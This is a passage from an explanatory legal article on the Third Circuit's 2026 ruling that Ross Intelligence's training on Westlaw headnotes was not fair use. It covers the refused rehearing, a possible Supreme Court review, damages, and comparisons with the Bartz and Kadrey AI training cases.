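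His remark about free opinions is true of copyright but less so of cost. Ross had to pay for its collection of opinions, and finding the right opinion takes time or money. A better search engine would have helped people find it, but training on headnotes wasn't the only way to build one, and a product priced in line with Westlaw's wouldn't have done much for people who couldn't afford Westlaw. The concern about competition is more serious, but it applies to Thomson Reuters's market position in general and would be just as serious if Ross had never used a headnote.

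On appeal, Ross repeated its claims about access and AI development, but the panel still found the use unfair. Montgomery-Reeves addressed the innovation argument at the start of her opinion, writing that new technology is "often at the forefront of our copyright cases" and that the court regularly applies the same old principles to it.

### The final weighing

In 2025 Bibas found that each side had won two of the four fair use factors. He ruled for Thomson Reuters because he gave more weight to the effect on the market and less to the nature of the work. The panel found that the amount taken favoured Thomson Reuters instead of Ross, which left Ross with one factor only slightly in its favour.

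Counting the factors makes the case look more lopsided than it was, because they overlap. Ross could have worked from the opinions, which hurt it on both purpose and amount, and it competed with Westlaw, which hurt it on both purpose and market. A court that excused the copying under the first factor would probably also have seen the third differently, and might have treated some of Westlaw's losses as ordinary competition.

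| Factor | Bibas, February 2025 | The panel, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character of the use | Thomson Reuters: commercial and not transformative | Thomson Reuters: commercial and "minimally transformative, at best" |
| Nature of the original work | Ross: creative enough for copyright, but not very creative | Ross, slightly: published and largely factual |
| Amount taken | Ross: no headnote reached the public | Thomson Reuters: more than necessary, and each headnote is a complete work |
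| Effect on the market | Thomson Reuters: harm to the market for research platforms and a potential market for training data | Thomson Reuters: a substitute in Westlaw's own market |
| **Result** | **Not fair use** | **Not fair use** |

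## The request for rehearing and its refusal

After a three-judge panel ruled against it, Ross asked the Third Circuit for a rehearing. Within days of the ruling, Ross had already said it intended to go to the Supreme Court, according to PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence reportedly plans to ask the Supreme Court to review* (2026). It could have gone there without seeking a rehearing, but a rehearing would have given it another chance to get the decision overturned.

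### Two kinds of rehearing

A request for panel rehearing goes back to the judges who decided the case. The losing party has to identify particular points of law or fact that the judges overlooked or misunderstood. Such a request works best for correcting a small error, such as a misread date, because judges seldom abandon a result they have just explained at length.

Rehearing en banc means reconsideration by the full appeals court. Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 40 has covered both kinds since December 2024, when amendments adopted by the US Supreme Court (2024) moved the en banc provisions there from Rule 35. The rule describes panel rehearing as "the ordinary means of reconsidering a panel decision" and en banc rehearing as "not favored". A party that wants the full court has to begin its petition by claiming at least one of four grounds:

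1. The panel's decision conflicts with another decision of the same court.
2. It conflicts with a decision of the Supreme Court.
3. It conflicts with an authoritative decision of another federal appeals court.
4. The case involves a question of exceptional importance.

According to the Third Circuit's own *Post-Decision Practice Information Sheet*, the court doesn't ordinarily rehear a case en banc if the panel stated the law correctly and the only dispute is how it applies to the facts. Suppose a panel holds that drivers must stop at a red light, then finds that the light was amber. A driver who insists it was red is disputing the application of the law, and the full court would normally leave the decision alone. It would be more likely to rehear the case if the panel had misstated the law by holding that drivers may go through a red light.

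A lawyer who petitions the Third Circuit must also state that they believe, "based on a reasoned and professional judgment", that the case meets one of the grounds. If the lawyer claims exceptional importance, they must state the issue in one sentence. Ross had to fit any complaints about originality, merger and the fair use factors into 3,900 words, the limit for the whole petition. The court hears no oral argument on whether to grant a petition.

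### Who votes, and how often petitions succeed

Only judges who are in regular active service and not disqualified may vote on whether to rehear a case en banc. This excludes judges on senior status, a form of semi-retirement. Rehearing requires a majority of the eligible judges, but the court need not vote unless one of them asks for a vote. The winning side may respond to the petition only if the court asks it to, and the court ordinarily won't grant rehearing without asking for a response.

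The Third Circuit has fourteen active judgeships. Bibas holds one, but the law bars judges from hearing appeals from their own decisions, which should have kept him out of this vote. If every other seat was filled and nobody else was disqualified, thirteen judges could vote and Ross needed seven of them. Members of the original panel can also vote if they are in active service. If all three voted and stood by their ruling, Ross needed seven votes from the other ten judges.

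The Third Circuit has in recent years sat en banc in roughly one of every 1,000 cases it decides, according to *Third Circuit en banc procedure*, an undated guide on CA3blog, a blog about the court. A petitioner's chances are better than that, because the figure includes cases in which nobody asked for rehearing. But even if losing parties had petitioned in just one case out of twenty, only about 2% of those petitions would have succeeded.

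### Ross asks for more time

A party in a private civil case has 14 days from the judgment to seek rehearing, which gave Ross until 13 October. On 7 October it asked for another 21 days. PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence tells the Third Circuit it will petition for rehearing* (2026) reports that Ross justified the request by saying that the copyright issues were complex and that no appeals court had ruled on fair use in AI training before. Thomson Reuters did not oppose the request.

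The court's clerk granted the extension on 13 October and set a new deadline of 3 November, according to PayAuthors' *Third Circuit gives ROSS Intelligence until Nov. 3 to seek rehearing* (2026). Because the request was unopposed and a clerk granted it, the extension did not indicate what the judges thought. Ross's reasons for needing more time, however, resembled a claim of exceptional importance.

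### "The wrong question"

In its petition, Ross told the full court that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question", according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*. This was a sensible way to frame the complaint in the Third Circuit because asking the wrong question is a mistake about the law itself, which can affect later cases. If the panel had instead answered the right questions badly, Ross would mostly have been disputing how the law applied to its own conduct.

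Ross had said in its briefs and at the June hearing which questions it thought the panel should answer. The table compares those questions with the ones the panel answered.

| Issue | What Ross had asked the panel to consider | What the panel considered |
|---|---|---|
| Originality | Whether anyone can own a short quotation or paraphrase of a judge's holding | Whether the headnotes show a creative spark |
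| Purpose | What Ross did with the headnotes | What Ross's product was for |
| Reason for copying | Whether Ross had a legitimate purpose | Whether Ross needed the headnotes or just found them easier |
| Amount taken | How small a share of Westlaw's headnotes Ross used | Whether Ross took more than it needed |
| Market | Whether headnotes have a market of their own | Whether Ross was building a substitute for Westlaw |

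En banc rehearing requires a conflict with another decision or an exceptionally important question. Ross disagreed with the panel on every point, but that alone was not enough.

Originality gave the full court the least reason to rehear the case. The panel applied the Supreme Court's test from *Feist*, and Ross framed the question as if quotation and paraphrase were the same. None of the 2,243 headnotes in the judgment was a verbatim quotation, so the full court could have agreed with Ross about quotations without changing the judgment.

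Ross could find some support on the question of purpose in *Warhol*, where the Supreme Court looked at one particular use of the portrait, but the Court compared purposes there much as the panel did. Ross objected to how broadly the panel described the purpose of the copying. The Supreme Court has never settled how broad that description should be, so it is hard to say the panel's choice conflicts with the Court's decisions.

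The panel's distinction between copying because it is easier and copying because it is necessary was more open to attack. If the panel meant that copying must always be necessary to be fair use, its ruling would be hard to reconcile with *Google v. Oracle*, which Google won without strictly needing most of the code it copied. The ruling can also be read more narrowly, to mean that saving time doesn't excuse copying by a commercial rival whose purpose is nearly the same as the original's. That reading avoids the conflict, and the panel needed nothing broader to decide against Ross.

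The panel differed most clearly from another appeals court on the amount taken, where it did not follow the Second Circuit's ruling on Google's book search, as Bibas had. Correcting even this might not have changed the outcome, because Bibas had found that this factor favoured Ross and still ruled against it. Judges have little reason to convene the whole court over a point that would not change who wins.

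Ross's objection about the market depended largely on its objection about purpose. The Third Circuit could distinguish *Sony v. Connectix* without rejecting it, because the copying there was both modestly transformative and necessary.

A conflict within the Third Circuit was also possible in principle, since Ross had told the panel that *UpCodes* required a ruling for Ross. But that case concerned text adopted as law, and headnotes never become law.

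The remaining ground, exceptional importance, was probably Ross's best. The ruling was the first of its kind, and the case drew interest from well outside legal publishing. ChatGPT Is Eating the World lists twenty-two outside briefs from the earlier stage of the appeal, including one from five film companies, one from two music trade groups and one from three technology trade groups.

But the importance of AI training doesn't make every case about it a good one for the full court. Montgomery-Reeves had called this an ordinary copyright dispute, and Ross's product generated no new text. The facts that weakened Ross's defense also made its case a poor basis for a general rule. A judge who thought the fair use question extremely important could reasonably prefer to wait for a case about a chatbot, which generates new text, and a copyright owner whose product is not a search engine.

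### The order of 2 December

The court refused the petition on 2 December. Faisal gives no vote count and mentions no dissent. Refusals in the Third Circuit normally use standard wording, which says that no judge who joined the panel's decision asked for rehearing and that a majority of the active judges did not vote for it. The court can use that wording whether no judge took any interest in the petition or it failed by a single vote.

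Other courts sometimes disclose more. In the D.C. Circuit's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a dispute over whether a work made by AI alone can be copyrighted, the order refusing rehearing listed eleven active judges and one senior judge, and recorded that none had asked for a vote. A judge who disagrees with a refusal can also publish a dissent, and parties often quote these dissents when they ask the Supreme Court to review the case.

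Ross's lawyer, Yaira Dubin of Gibson Dunn, responded that the ruling exposes AI developers to severe liability, Faisal reports. Thomson Reuters made no public comment. Dubin was describing the consequences of the September decision. The refusal didn't add to them, because the full court made no new findings against Ross and announced no rule for other developers.

The refusal did not mean that the full court agreed with the panel, because judges vote against rehearing for other reasons too. A judge may think that the case depends too much on its own facts, that a better one is likely to arrive soon, or that the Supreme Court may take up the issue anyway. The votes don't show which reason prevailed, and because the full court issued no opinion, lawyers in later cases can cite only the panel's reasoning.

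If the Third Circuit had granted the petition, it could have vacated the September ruling before the case was reargued. In an unrelated case, the Third Circuit (1999) voted for rehearing en banc and vacated the panel's opinion and judgment in the same order, five weeks after the panel issued them. Because the court refused to rehear Ross, later Third Circuit panels must follow the ruling as precedent until the full court or the Supreme Court overrules it. The full court can still consider AI training in another case.

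### Returning the case to Delaware

A case doesn't formally return to the trial court until the appeals court issues its mandate, which in the Third Circuit is normally a certified copy of the judgment with the opinion attached. Under Rule 41 of the appellate rules, a timely petition for rehearing delays the mandate until seven days after the court refuses the petition. The mandate is therefore due on 9 December unless the court orders otherwise. If Ross had sought neither more time nor rehearing, the court would have issued it on 20 October, seven weeks earlier.

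Ross could ask for a further stay while it prepares its Supreme Court petition. According to the Third Circuit's sheet, Ross would have to show that the petition would present a substantial question and that there is good cause to wait. A stay normally lasts no more than 90 days, but it can continue if Ross files the petition during that time.

Ross can petition the Supreme Court without a stay, and the Third Circuit wants lawyers to request one only when the mandate would have a substantive effect. Ross could argue that it would here, because the Delaware court could resume work on the unresolved claims while the Supreme Court was still considering whether to review the Third Circuit's ruling. Ross, which closed in 2021, would then be paying for litigation in two courts. Thomson Reuters could reply that legal expense is an ordinary result of losing an appeal, and that it has already waited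 six years for a final judgment.

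## What can still happen in the case

Ross can ask the Supreme Court to review the September ruling, and Thomson Reuters can ask the Delaware court to finish the lawsuit. Both can happen at once unless a court puts the Delaware proceedings on hold.

### The petition to the Supreme Court

Ross's lawyer, Yaira Dubin, confirmed after the refusal that the company will ask the Supreme Court to take the case, according to Faisal.

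A losing party has 90 days to petition for certiorari, which asks the Supreme Court to review a lower court's decision. The Court can decline. Ross asked for rehearing in time, so its 90 days run from the refusal on 2 December and end on 2 March 2027. A justice can extend that deadline for good cause by up to 60 days, to early May.

If Ross petitioned the Supreme Court, Thomson Reuters would have 30 days to respond, but it could choose not to unless the Court asked for a response. Four of the nine justices must vote to hear a case, and it takes a majority to overturn the ruling. The Court usually fills its calendar for each term by mid-January, so if it agreed to hear a petition filed in March, it would probably hear argument after October 2027 and might not decide until mid-2028.

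The justices agree to hear only about one petition in a hundred. Rule 10 of the Court's rules asks for "compelling reasons" and gives examples. Three of them might fit Ross's case:

1. The ruling conflicts with another federal appeals court's decision on the same important matter.
2. It conflicts with the Supreme Court's own decisions.
3. It decides an important question of federal law that the Supreme Court has not settled but should.

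Under the same rule, the Court rarely takes a case in which the lower court stated the law correctly and may only have misapplied it, so Ross's complaint that the panel "asked the wrong question" is useful here too. Arguing that the panel departed from *UpCodes* will no longer help Ross much, because the Supreme Court generally leaves each appeals court to resolve conflicts among its own decisions.

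### Whether the justices should wait

Ross's best ground for Supreme Court review is the third, that the case raises an important and unsettled question. Copyright law is national, but only the Third Circuit has an appellate ruling on AI training. The circuit is small, but it includes Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, so copyright owners can sue them there. The facts about Ross's product are also largely undisputed, so the justices could concentrate on the law.

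Ross can also claim a conflict between appeals courts. IPWatchdog's *ROSS Intelligence Appeals Originality, Fair Use Rulings* (2025) reports Ross's argument that the headnotes have the same defects as the case reports for which West lost in *Matthew Bender*. That case concerned other additions to judicial opinions, so the Third Circuit could protect headnotes without contradicting it. The panel's treatment of the amount copied is harder to reconcile with the Second Circuit's ruling on Google's book search, but that conflict would be over one fair use factor, not over whether AI training is fair use.

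The Supreme Court has a strong reason to wait, because no other appeals court has ruled on AI training yet. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the panel stressed this was not a generative AI case, and that copyright lawyers expect pending suits to test its reasoning almost immediately. Waiting would let the justices compare several appellate opinions and choose a case about a more typical product.

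The Supreme Court could also rule for Ross without answering the question about AI training, by holding that the headnotes weren't original. Ross could avoid this by asking the Court to review only fair use, but it would give up an argument that could end the claim over the headnotes. The justices can also accept one question and refuse another.

The lawsuit is unfinished. The Supreme Court may review an interlocutory ruling but usually prefers to wait for a final judgment, because the rest of the case may change the dispute or end it. In *Google v. Oracle*, the Court refused Google's first petition in 2015, when the trial court still had to consider fair use. It accepted a second petition in 2019, after an appeals court had rejected the fair use defence, although a trial on damages remained. Ross's position looks more like Google's in 2019.

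Ross's closure in 2021 is a weaker reason for the Supreme Court to decline the case. The dispute is still live because Thomson Reuters wants a judgment against Ross, and Ross has lawyers willing to argue its side. But a ruling for Ross wouldn't put its search engine back on the market, and the justices might prefer a defendant whose current business depends on the ruling.

The case for waiting is stronger for now. Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) reports that on 2 March 2026 the Court refused to hear *Thaler*, another first-of-its-kind AI copyright dispute, which concerned works made by AI alone. That refusal doesn't predict much about how the Court would treat a case on AI training, but it shows that being the first case of its kind was not enough to get a hearing. Ross's chances would improve considerably if, before the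 justices voted, another appeals court approved AI training on reasoning that contradicted the panel's.

If the Supreme Court refused to hear the case, the Third Circuit's ruling would stay in force, but Ross could bring the same questions to the Court again after a final judgment in Delaware and another appeal. Faisal's claim that a refusal would leave the ruling as "the final word" is therefore too strong. A refusal also wouldn't mean that the justices agreed with the panel.

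### The national-security argument

In its September 2025 brief, quoted by Law360, Ross said its search engine rests on "the same fundamental technology as any AI model". Ross argued that all such technology needs large amounts of training data, so the ruling against it risked ending an American lead in AI that was fundamental to national security.

Ross returned to the subject of national security in a letter to the panel on 12 March 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026), Ross cited two new court filings against the Defense Department by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Ross said the filings confirmed that a finding of fair use in AI training was "paramount" to national security, because the government "heavily relies on AI models" that need training data.

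National security is not one of the four fair use factors. A court could consider it as a public benefit of the copying, as *Google v. Oracle* allows, but would then have to ask how this particular copying benefited the public. The government's use of large AI models doesn't show that it needs a legal search engine trained on Westlaw's headnotes. Ross's argument works only if a ruling against its product would also stop companies from training the models the government uses. That is far from certain, because the panel relied on direct competition and free alternatives.

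### What the Justice Department said

Ross got more direct help on 1 September 2026, when the Justice Department told a federal court in New York that training large language models (LLMs) on copyrighted text is fair use. LLMs are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The department filed its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) in the combined copyright suits against OpenAI, which include one by the New York Times. The statement was not about Ross. A federal law, 28 U.S.C. § 517, lets the department argue for the government's interests in a case to which the government isn't a party.

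Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation* says the filing appears to be the government's first direct intervention in the AI-training suits. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the administration had already said in a national policy framework that it considered such training lawful, but it acknowledged contrary arguments and wanted the courts to decide.

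The U.S. Department of Justice cited national security as one of its interests, arguing that rules making AI much harder to develop would help foreign adversaries who don't face the same limits. It also warned that if developers had to buy licences, perhaps only the largest technology companies could afford them.

The department's legal argument treats collecting texts, training a model on them, and producing answers as separate stages, and addresses only training. The department called training transformative because the developer copies an article to build an interactive model, while the article's purpose is to inform or entertain readers. In its view, training shows the public nothing, so any harm from a model's answers is a separate question.

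The department gave the example of the novelist Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how the sentences worked. It argued that if learning and later writing were one continuous use, Didion would have owed Hemingway something each time she published. The department was disputing a California judge's suggestion, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, that AI-written books could harm the market for the books used in training without resembling any of them.

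### How far the statement helps Ross

Ross quickly sent the Third Circuit a letter about the United States' statement of interest, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *ROSS Intelligence informs Third Circuit of United States' Statement of Interest* (2026) reported on 4 September. Appellate Rule 28(j) lets a party use such a letter, of no more than 350 words, to point out new authorities after the briefs are filed. Thomson Reuters answered that the statement did not support Ross's fair use defence, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*.

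Parts of the department's analysis support Ross. The department judged training separately from the finished product, as Ross had asked the panel to do. It relied on the book-search ruling to measure the amount taken by what the public can read, and Ross's customers could not read the headnotes. It counted market harm only from products that substitute for the author's own expression. By that standard, Westlaw's loss of customers to a search engine that quoted public judicial opinions might not count.

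Thomson Reuters still has a good answer. The U.S. Department of Justice wrote about LLMs, did not mention Ross, and said that fair use depends on the specific facts and uses in each case. Westlaw's headnotes and Ross's search engine both help lawyers find relevant law, whereas a newspaper article and a chatbot have plainly different purposes. The department also took the phrase "transformative—spectacularly so" from *Bartz v. Anthropic*, which distinguished LLM training from what Ross did.

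The Didion comparison also holds only in part. Like Didion, Ross copied to learn and didn't publish the copies. But Didion wanted to learn from Hemingway's sentences themselves, while Ross didn't need the editors' wording.

The panel ruled against Ross four weeks after the department filed its statement of interest. Courts do not have to follow such statements, although judges may find them persuasive. Fischer and Flynn (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that the filing surprised both the Copyright Office and the Patent and Trademark Office. Publishers criticised it, and the head of the publisher Ziff Davis called its argument muddled. The department had warned of the burdens of licensing but had taken no position on whether a licensing system was feasible.

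### What the government could do next

The federal government can take part in a Supreme Court case without being a party. Before voting on a petition, the justices sometimes ask the solicitor general, who represents the government before the Court, whether they should take the case. An invitation would add months, since the solicitor general normally consults the relevant agencies before replying. The government can also file a brief without an invitation, most often after the Court has agreed to hear a case.

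The justices usually follow the solicitor general's advice, but not always. They took *Google v. Oracle* in 2019 against the government's recommendation.

Ross would like the government's support, but the solicitor general could use the Justice Department's reasoning to argue for or against Supreme Court review now. The government could ask the Court to correct the panel's method before other judges apply it to LLMs, or it could say the Court should wait because Ross's search engine is so different from an LLM. Asking the Court to wait would be less risky for the government, because if the Court took the case and Ross lost on its unfavourable facts, the opinion might contain language that hurt LLM developers.

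### What remains for the Delaware court

The September ruling settled the main copyright questions about 2,243 of the 21,787 headnotes that Thomson Reuters had accused Ross of infringing. About 19,500 headnotes and several other claims remain unresolved.

| Part of the case | Ruling so far | Question left |
|---|---|---|
| 2,243 headnotes | Ross infringed them if the copyrights are valid | Whether some copyrights had expired or lacked a valid registration |
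| 587 more from the same batch | The headnotes are original | Whether the memo questions unlawfully copied them |
| 5,367 in a second batch | The headnotes are original | The same |
| About 13,600 others | The headnotes are original | The same |
| Key Number System | It is original | Whether and how Ross used it |
| 500 opinions with Westlaw's additions | None on infringement | How Ross accessed the material, and how much of it |
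| Interference with contract | The claim about building a competing product fails | The claims about the bot and shared passwords |

Even the 2,243 headnotes aren't quite settled, because Bibas made his judgment depend on a jury's findings about which copyrights were valid. West has published headnotes since the nineteenth century, and the copyright on one first published in 1915 had expired by the time Ross was buying training memos. The parties also dispute which headnotes Thomson Reuters's registrations cover.

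The other headnotes will be harder for Thomson Reuters, because Bibas has already picked the clearest ones from the batch he examined. Ross will have trouble reviving its fair use defence for them, since the courts' reasoning wasn't limited to the 2,243 headnotes. Ross can still argue that a memo question came from the judge's words or wasn't similar enough to the headnote. If each claim had to be proved separately, a jury that spent two minutes on each of 19,500 headnotes would need 650 hours. Thomson Reuters might prefer to drop some claims, and that decision may depend on how the court calculates damages.

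### What Ross might owe

Neither the trial court nor the panel has awarded Thomson Reuters any money. The Copyright Act lets a copyright owner who wins recover its actual losses plus the infringer's profits from the copying, or choose statutory damages instead at any time before final judgment.

To recover actual losses, Thomson Reuters would have to show that customers left Westlaw because of the copying and wouldn't have switched to a lawfully trained product anyway.

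Statutory damages avoid that problem. Under 17 U.S.C. § 504(c), the award is normally between $750 and $30,000 for each work infringed, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. A reduced minimum of $200 applies to some innocent infringers, but Bibas ruled it out because Westlaw's headnotes carry a copyright notice.

The amount of statutory damages therefore depends mostly on how many works Ross infringed. Section 504(c) treats all parts of a compilation as one work. The table shows the possible totals, including a hypothetical in which the headnotes belong to 40 separate compilations.

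| Works counted | Minimum | Ordinary maximum | Maximum if wilful |
|---|---|---|---|
| One compilation | $750 | $30,000 | $150,000 |
| 40 compilations | $30,000 | $1,200,000 | $6,000,000 |
| 2,243 separate headnotes | $1,682,250 | $67,290,000 | $336,450,000 |
| All 21,787 headnotes, if Thomson Reuters won on every one | $16,340,250 | $653,610,000 | $3,268,050,000 |

No court has decided how to count the works in this case. Bibas had found copyright in both the compilation and the individual headnotes, and he expected Thomson Reuters to choose which to take to trial. He said that if damages depend on specific headnotes, a jury must decide which copyrights are valid.

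Other courts have counted differently. In *Bryant v. Media Right Productions* (2010), the Second Circuit allowed one award for each album, not each song, because the owners had issued the songs as albums. In *Sullivan v. Flora* (2019), the Seventh Circuit asked whether each of an artist's 33 illustrations had independent economic value.

Either approach could hurt Thomson Reuters, which publishes its headnotes together on Westlaw and doesn't sell them one at a time. Its best reply is that both courts treated a headnote as a complete work. But the statute's rule would have little effect if it didn't apply to parts that could have their own copyrights, such as the songs on an album. It therefore seems more natural to count the headnotes as a small number of compilations, though Thomson Reuters could argue that lawyers use and value them individually.

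Both sides have reason to change their earlier emphasis. Ross told the appeals court that this wasn't a compilation case, but treating the 2,243 headnotes as one compilation would cut its maximum liability for them by more than $336 million. Thomson Reuters relied partly on its selection and arrangement to show originality, but it would now benefit from counting every headnote separately. If the court did count one compilation, proving that Ross copied thousands more headnotes from it wouldn't raise the maximum.

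Wilfulness also remains open. Thomson Reuters can point out that Ross went ahead after being refused a licence, and Bibas thought a reasonable jury might see bad faith in that. Ross can answer that it didn't tell LegalEase to use Westlaw, and that LegalEase had warned its drafters not to just copy and paste headnotes. Even if a jury finds wilfulness, it could award well below the maximum.

Whether liability would be as "severe" as Dubin warns depends heavily on how the court counts the infringed works. A $150,000 award would be small compared with the cost of six years of litigation, but $336 million would ruin most start-ups. The Copyright Act also lets a court make the loser pay reasonable legal fees, which could exceed the damages if the court counted only one compilation. To receive either statutory damages or fees, the owner generally must have registered the work before the infringement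 began. A court can also order an infringer to stop copying or to destroy its copies. Because Ross closed in 2021, such an order would have little practical effect, and Thomson Reuters may struggle to collect a large award.

The parties could avoid a trial by settling, and Ross might then drop its Supreme Court petition. The September ruling would ordinarily stand, because the Supreme Court held in *U.S. Bancorp v. Bonner Mall* (1994) that a settlement doesn't normally entitle the losing side to have the decision against it vacated.

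## What the ruling means for generative AI

The panel decided a case about a search engine. Montgomery-Reeves wrote in the opinion that Ross's software "was not a generative AI". Bibas had similarly warned in his 2025 ruling that "only non-generative AI is before me today".

Thomson Reuters also wanted to keep the case separate from generative AI. "This is not a generative AI case," it told the appeals court, according to Practice Source. It sells its own AI research tools, so it had little reason to ask for a rule against all unlicensed training.

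The panel also kept its ruling on originality narrow. Brinsa reports that the panel expressly left open whether a headnote that copies a judge's words verbatim qualifies for copyright, because none of the 2,243 headnotes was a verbatim copy. A developer that trains on word-for-word extracts from public documents can still argue that nobody owns the extracts, even if a rival's editors chose them.

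The panel's reasons could apply to more than search engines. Ross lost because it built a rival product with much the same purpose from material it didn't need. A company could do the same with generative AI. Mondaq's *AI Training, Fair Use and the Burdens of Being First* made this point about Judge Bibas's 2025 ruling, much of which didn't depend on whether Ross's AI was generative.

### Where judges have to follow it

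The ruling binds later Third Circuit panels and the federal trial courts in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands. Judges elsewhere may adopt its reasoning or ignore it.

Even within the circuit, only the holding is binding, meaning the legal conclusion and the reasoning the panel needed to reach it. If a start-up in Pittsburgh copies a competitor's summaries to train a competing product, a judge there would have to find a real difference between that case and *Ross* before ruling for the start-up. If a novelist sues a chatbot company there, the judge would still have to consider what the product is for, but the answer might be different. The judge would also have to follow *UpCodes*, which favoured a company that copied text adopted as law.

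Suing in Delaware doesn't always get a copyright owner the benefit of the ruling. The publisher Ziff Davis sued OpenAI there in April 2025, but a judicial panel that groups related federal cases sent the suit to New York, where Judge Sidney Stein is handling it with the others. A judge who receives a transferred case generally follows his own circuit's precedents on federal law. Stein therefore has to follow the Second Circuit's ruling on Google's book search, even on the amount copied, where the Third Circuit panel took a different approach.

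### Two California rulings

Within two days of each other in June 2025, two judges on the same federal court in San Francisco ruled that training a large language model on books was fair use. Trial judges' rulings don't bind other judges, even on the same court, and these two judges disagreed on many points.

#### Bartz v. Anthropic

Three authors, led by the novelist Andrea Bartz, sued Anthropic over the books it used to develop Claude. Anthropic downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate sites and later bought millions of printed books, many of them second-hand. It cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. It kept the files in a central library and used parts of it for training.

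Judge William Alsup considered the training and the library separately. He called the training "exceedingly transformative", because the model learned from the books in order to write something different. The authors didn't claim that Claude had given users copies of their work, and Anthropic had added filters to prevent this. They complained that the model would help people produce competing books. Alsup compared this to complaining that schools teach children to write well, and held that copyright doesn't protect authors from that kind of competition.

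Alsup also approved the scanning of the printed books, since Anthropic had paid for each copy and only changed its format. But he sent the part of the case about the pirated library to trial. Anthropic had kept pirated files even after deciding not to train on them, so he treated building the library as a separate use, which the later training didn't excuse.

Anthropic settled before the trial. In September 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,100 for each of roughly 480,000 books, and to destroy the pirated files. The court gave its final approval in July 2026, according to the Rio Times's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). Statutory damages would have come to about $360 million at the minimum of $750 a book, and $72 billion at the maximum for wilful infringement. Ross may be able to argue that the thousands of headnotes at issue count as one compilation for damages.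 Anthropic had no such argument for most of the books, because their authors had published them separately.

The settlement ended the piracy claims before an appeals court could review Alsup's view of training. Under his ruling, a company that had bought and scanned every book would have had no comparable claims to settle.

#### Kadrey v. Meta

Thirteen authors, including Richard Kadrey and the comedian Sarah Silverman, sued Meta over its Llama models. Meta had discussed licences with publishers, then gave up and downloaded books from pirate libraries. Meta's expert tried to make Llama reproduce the authors' books and never got more than about 50 words from any of them.

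Judge Vince Chhabria also found the training highly transformative, since people read a novel for pleasure or instruction but use Llama for tasks such as drafting emails and translating. Alsup had treated the downloads as a separate use, but Chhabria judged them by their ultimate purpose, which was training. He did not yet rule on the authors' claim that Meta had also shared pirated files with other people while downloading them.

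Chhabria ruled for Meta reluctantly. He thought copying books without permission to train a model would be illegal in many circumstances, but that these authors had "made the wrong arguments". They argued that they had lost licence fees, which he rejected as circular, and that Llama could repeat their words, which it could barely do. His ruling covered only these thirteen authors.

| | *Ross* | *Bartz* | *Kadrey* |
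|---|---|---|---|
| **Material copied** | Westlaw headnotes | Books | Books |
| **How the company got it** | From a contractor with a Westlaw subscription | Pirate sites, and printed books it bought and scanned | Pirate libraries |
| **What the product gave users** | Quotations from judges | New text | New text |
| **Competition with the originals** | Direct: Ross wanted to replace Westlaw | None that copyright law recognizes, in Alsup's view | Possible, but the authors offered no real evidence |
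| **Result** | Not fair use | Training fair; pirated library not | Fair use |
| **Main reason** | Similar purpose, no need for the headnotes, and a substitute in the same market | Very different purpose, and no copies reached users | Very different purpose, and no proof of market harm |

Chhabria and the *Ross* panel both judged the copying by its ultimate purpose rather than by an intermediate step, but they reached opposite results. Chhabria linked Meta's piracy to a general-purpose model, which helped Meta. The panel linked the training memos to a rival of Westlaw, which hurt Ross. Alsup's method could hurt a developer with a highly transformative product, since he would still ask whether it had any right to the copies it kept.

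### Whether a flood of new text counts as harm

Chhabria wished the authors had made an argument called market dilution. A model trained on romance novels can help one person produce hundreds of new ones in a month. The new novels don't copy sentences from existing books, but they compete for the same readers, so human novelists sell less. Some then stop writing, which copyright is supposed to prevent.

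Chhabria thought this could decide many cases, though the result would depend on the kind of writing. People who want a book by a famous author won't accept a machine's imitation instead. News publishers and unknown writers of formulaic thrillers are more vulnerable. He rejected Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren because they can't produce nearly as many competing books as a machine can.

At least 44 of the 56 outside briefs filed with Judge Stein in the OpenAI litigation discuss the theory, according to Anna Kang's *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026). Kang quotes a brief from creative-industry unions that repeats an early OpenAI employee's prediction that genre fiction authors would come to worry about "us substituting for them on Amazon".

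In an article on the September ruling, Authors Alliance accused the panel of doing "a disservice to fair use". It told Stein that dilution is "ordinary competition". The Electronic Frontier Foundation gave the example of readers who buy AI-assisted romances instead of Julia Quinn's *Bridgerton* novels. It argued that Quinn has no right to keep the new books off the market if they don't infringe.

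*Ross* helps authors somewhat, because the panel found market harm even though Ross's product contained no headnotes. They can cite the ruling for the principle that a product may cause market harm even when its output copies nothing.

The principle has a limit, though, because Ross's product did the same job as Westlaw, while a chatbot may reduce sales across a whole genre without replacing any particular book. Each author would also have to show that training on protected books caused the lost sales, when a developer might have trained its model to write passable romances using only licensed and out-of-copyright books. This is difficult to prove, and the *Kadrey* plaintiffs made little attempt to do so.

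### Should AI companies worry?

The Copyright Alliance, a trade group for copyright owners, has become more confident since the appeal. In 2025, its *First of Its Kind Decision Finds AI Training Is Not Fair Use* said only that Bibas's ruling "could have implications" for generative AI cases. Nine days after the panel ruled, the group published Madigan (2026), *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*.

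In its brief to Stein, the Copyright Alliance (2026) cited *Ross* to argue that AI training does not serve a transformative purpose, and that a finding that it did wouldn't settle fair use. It also argued that *Warhol* undermined the older decisions OpenAI relies on, that the defendants are wrong to rely on *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, and that knowingly using pirated material should weigh heavily against a company.

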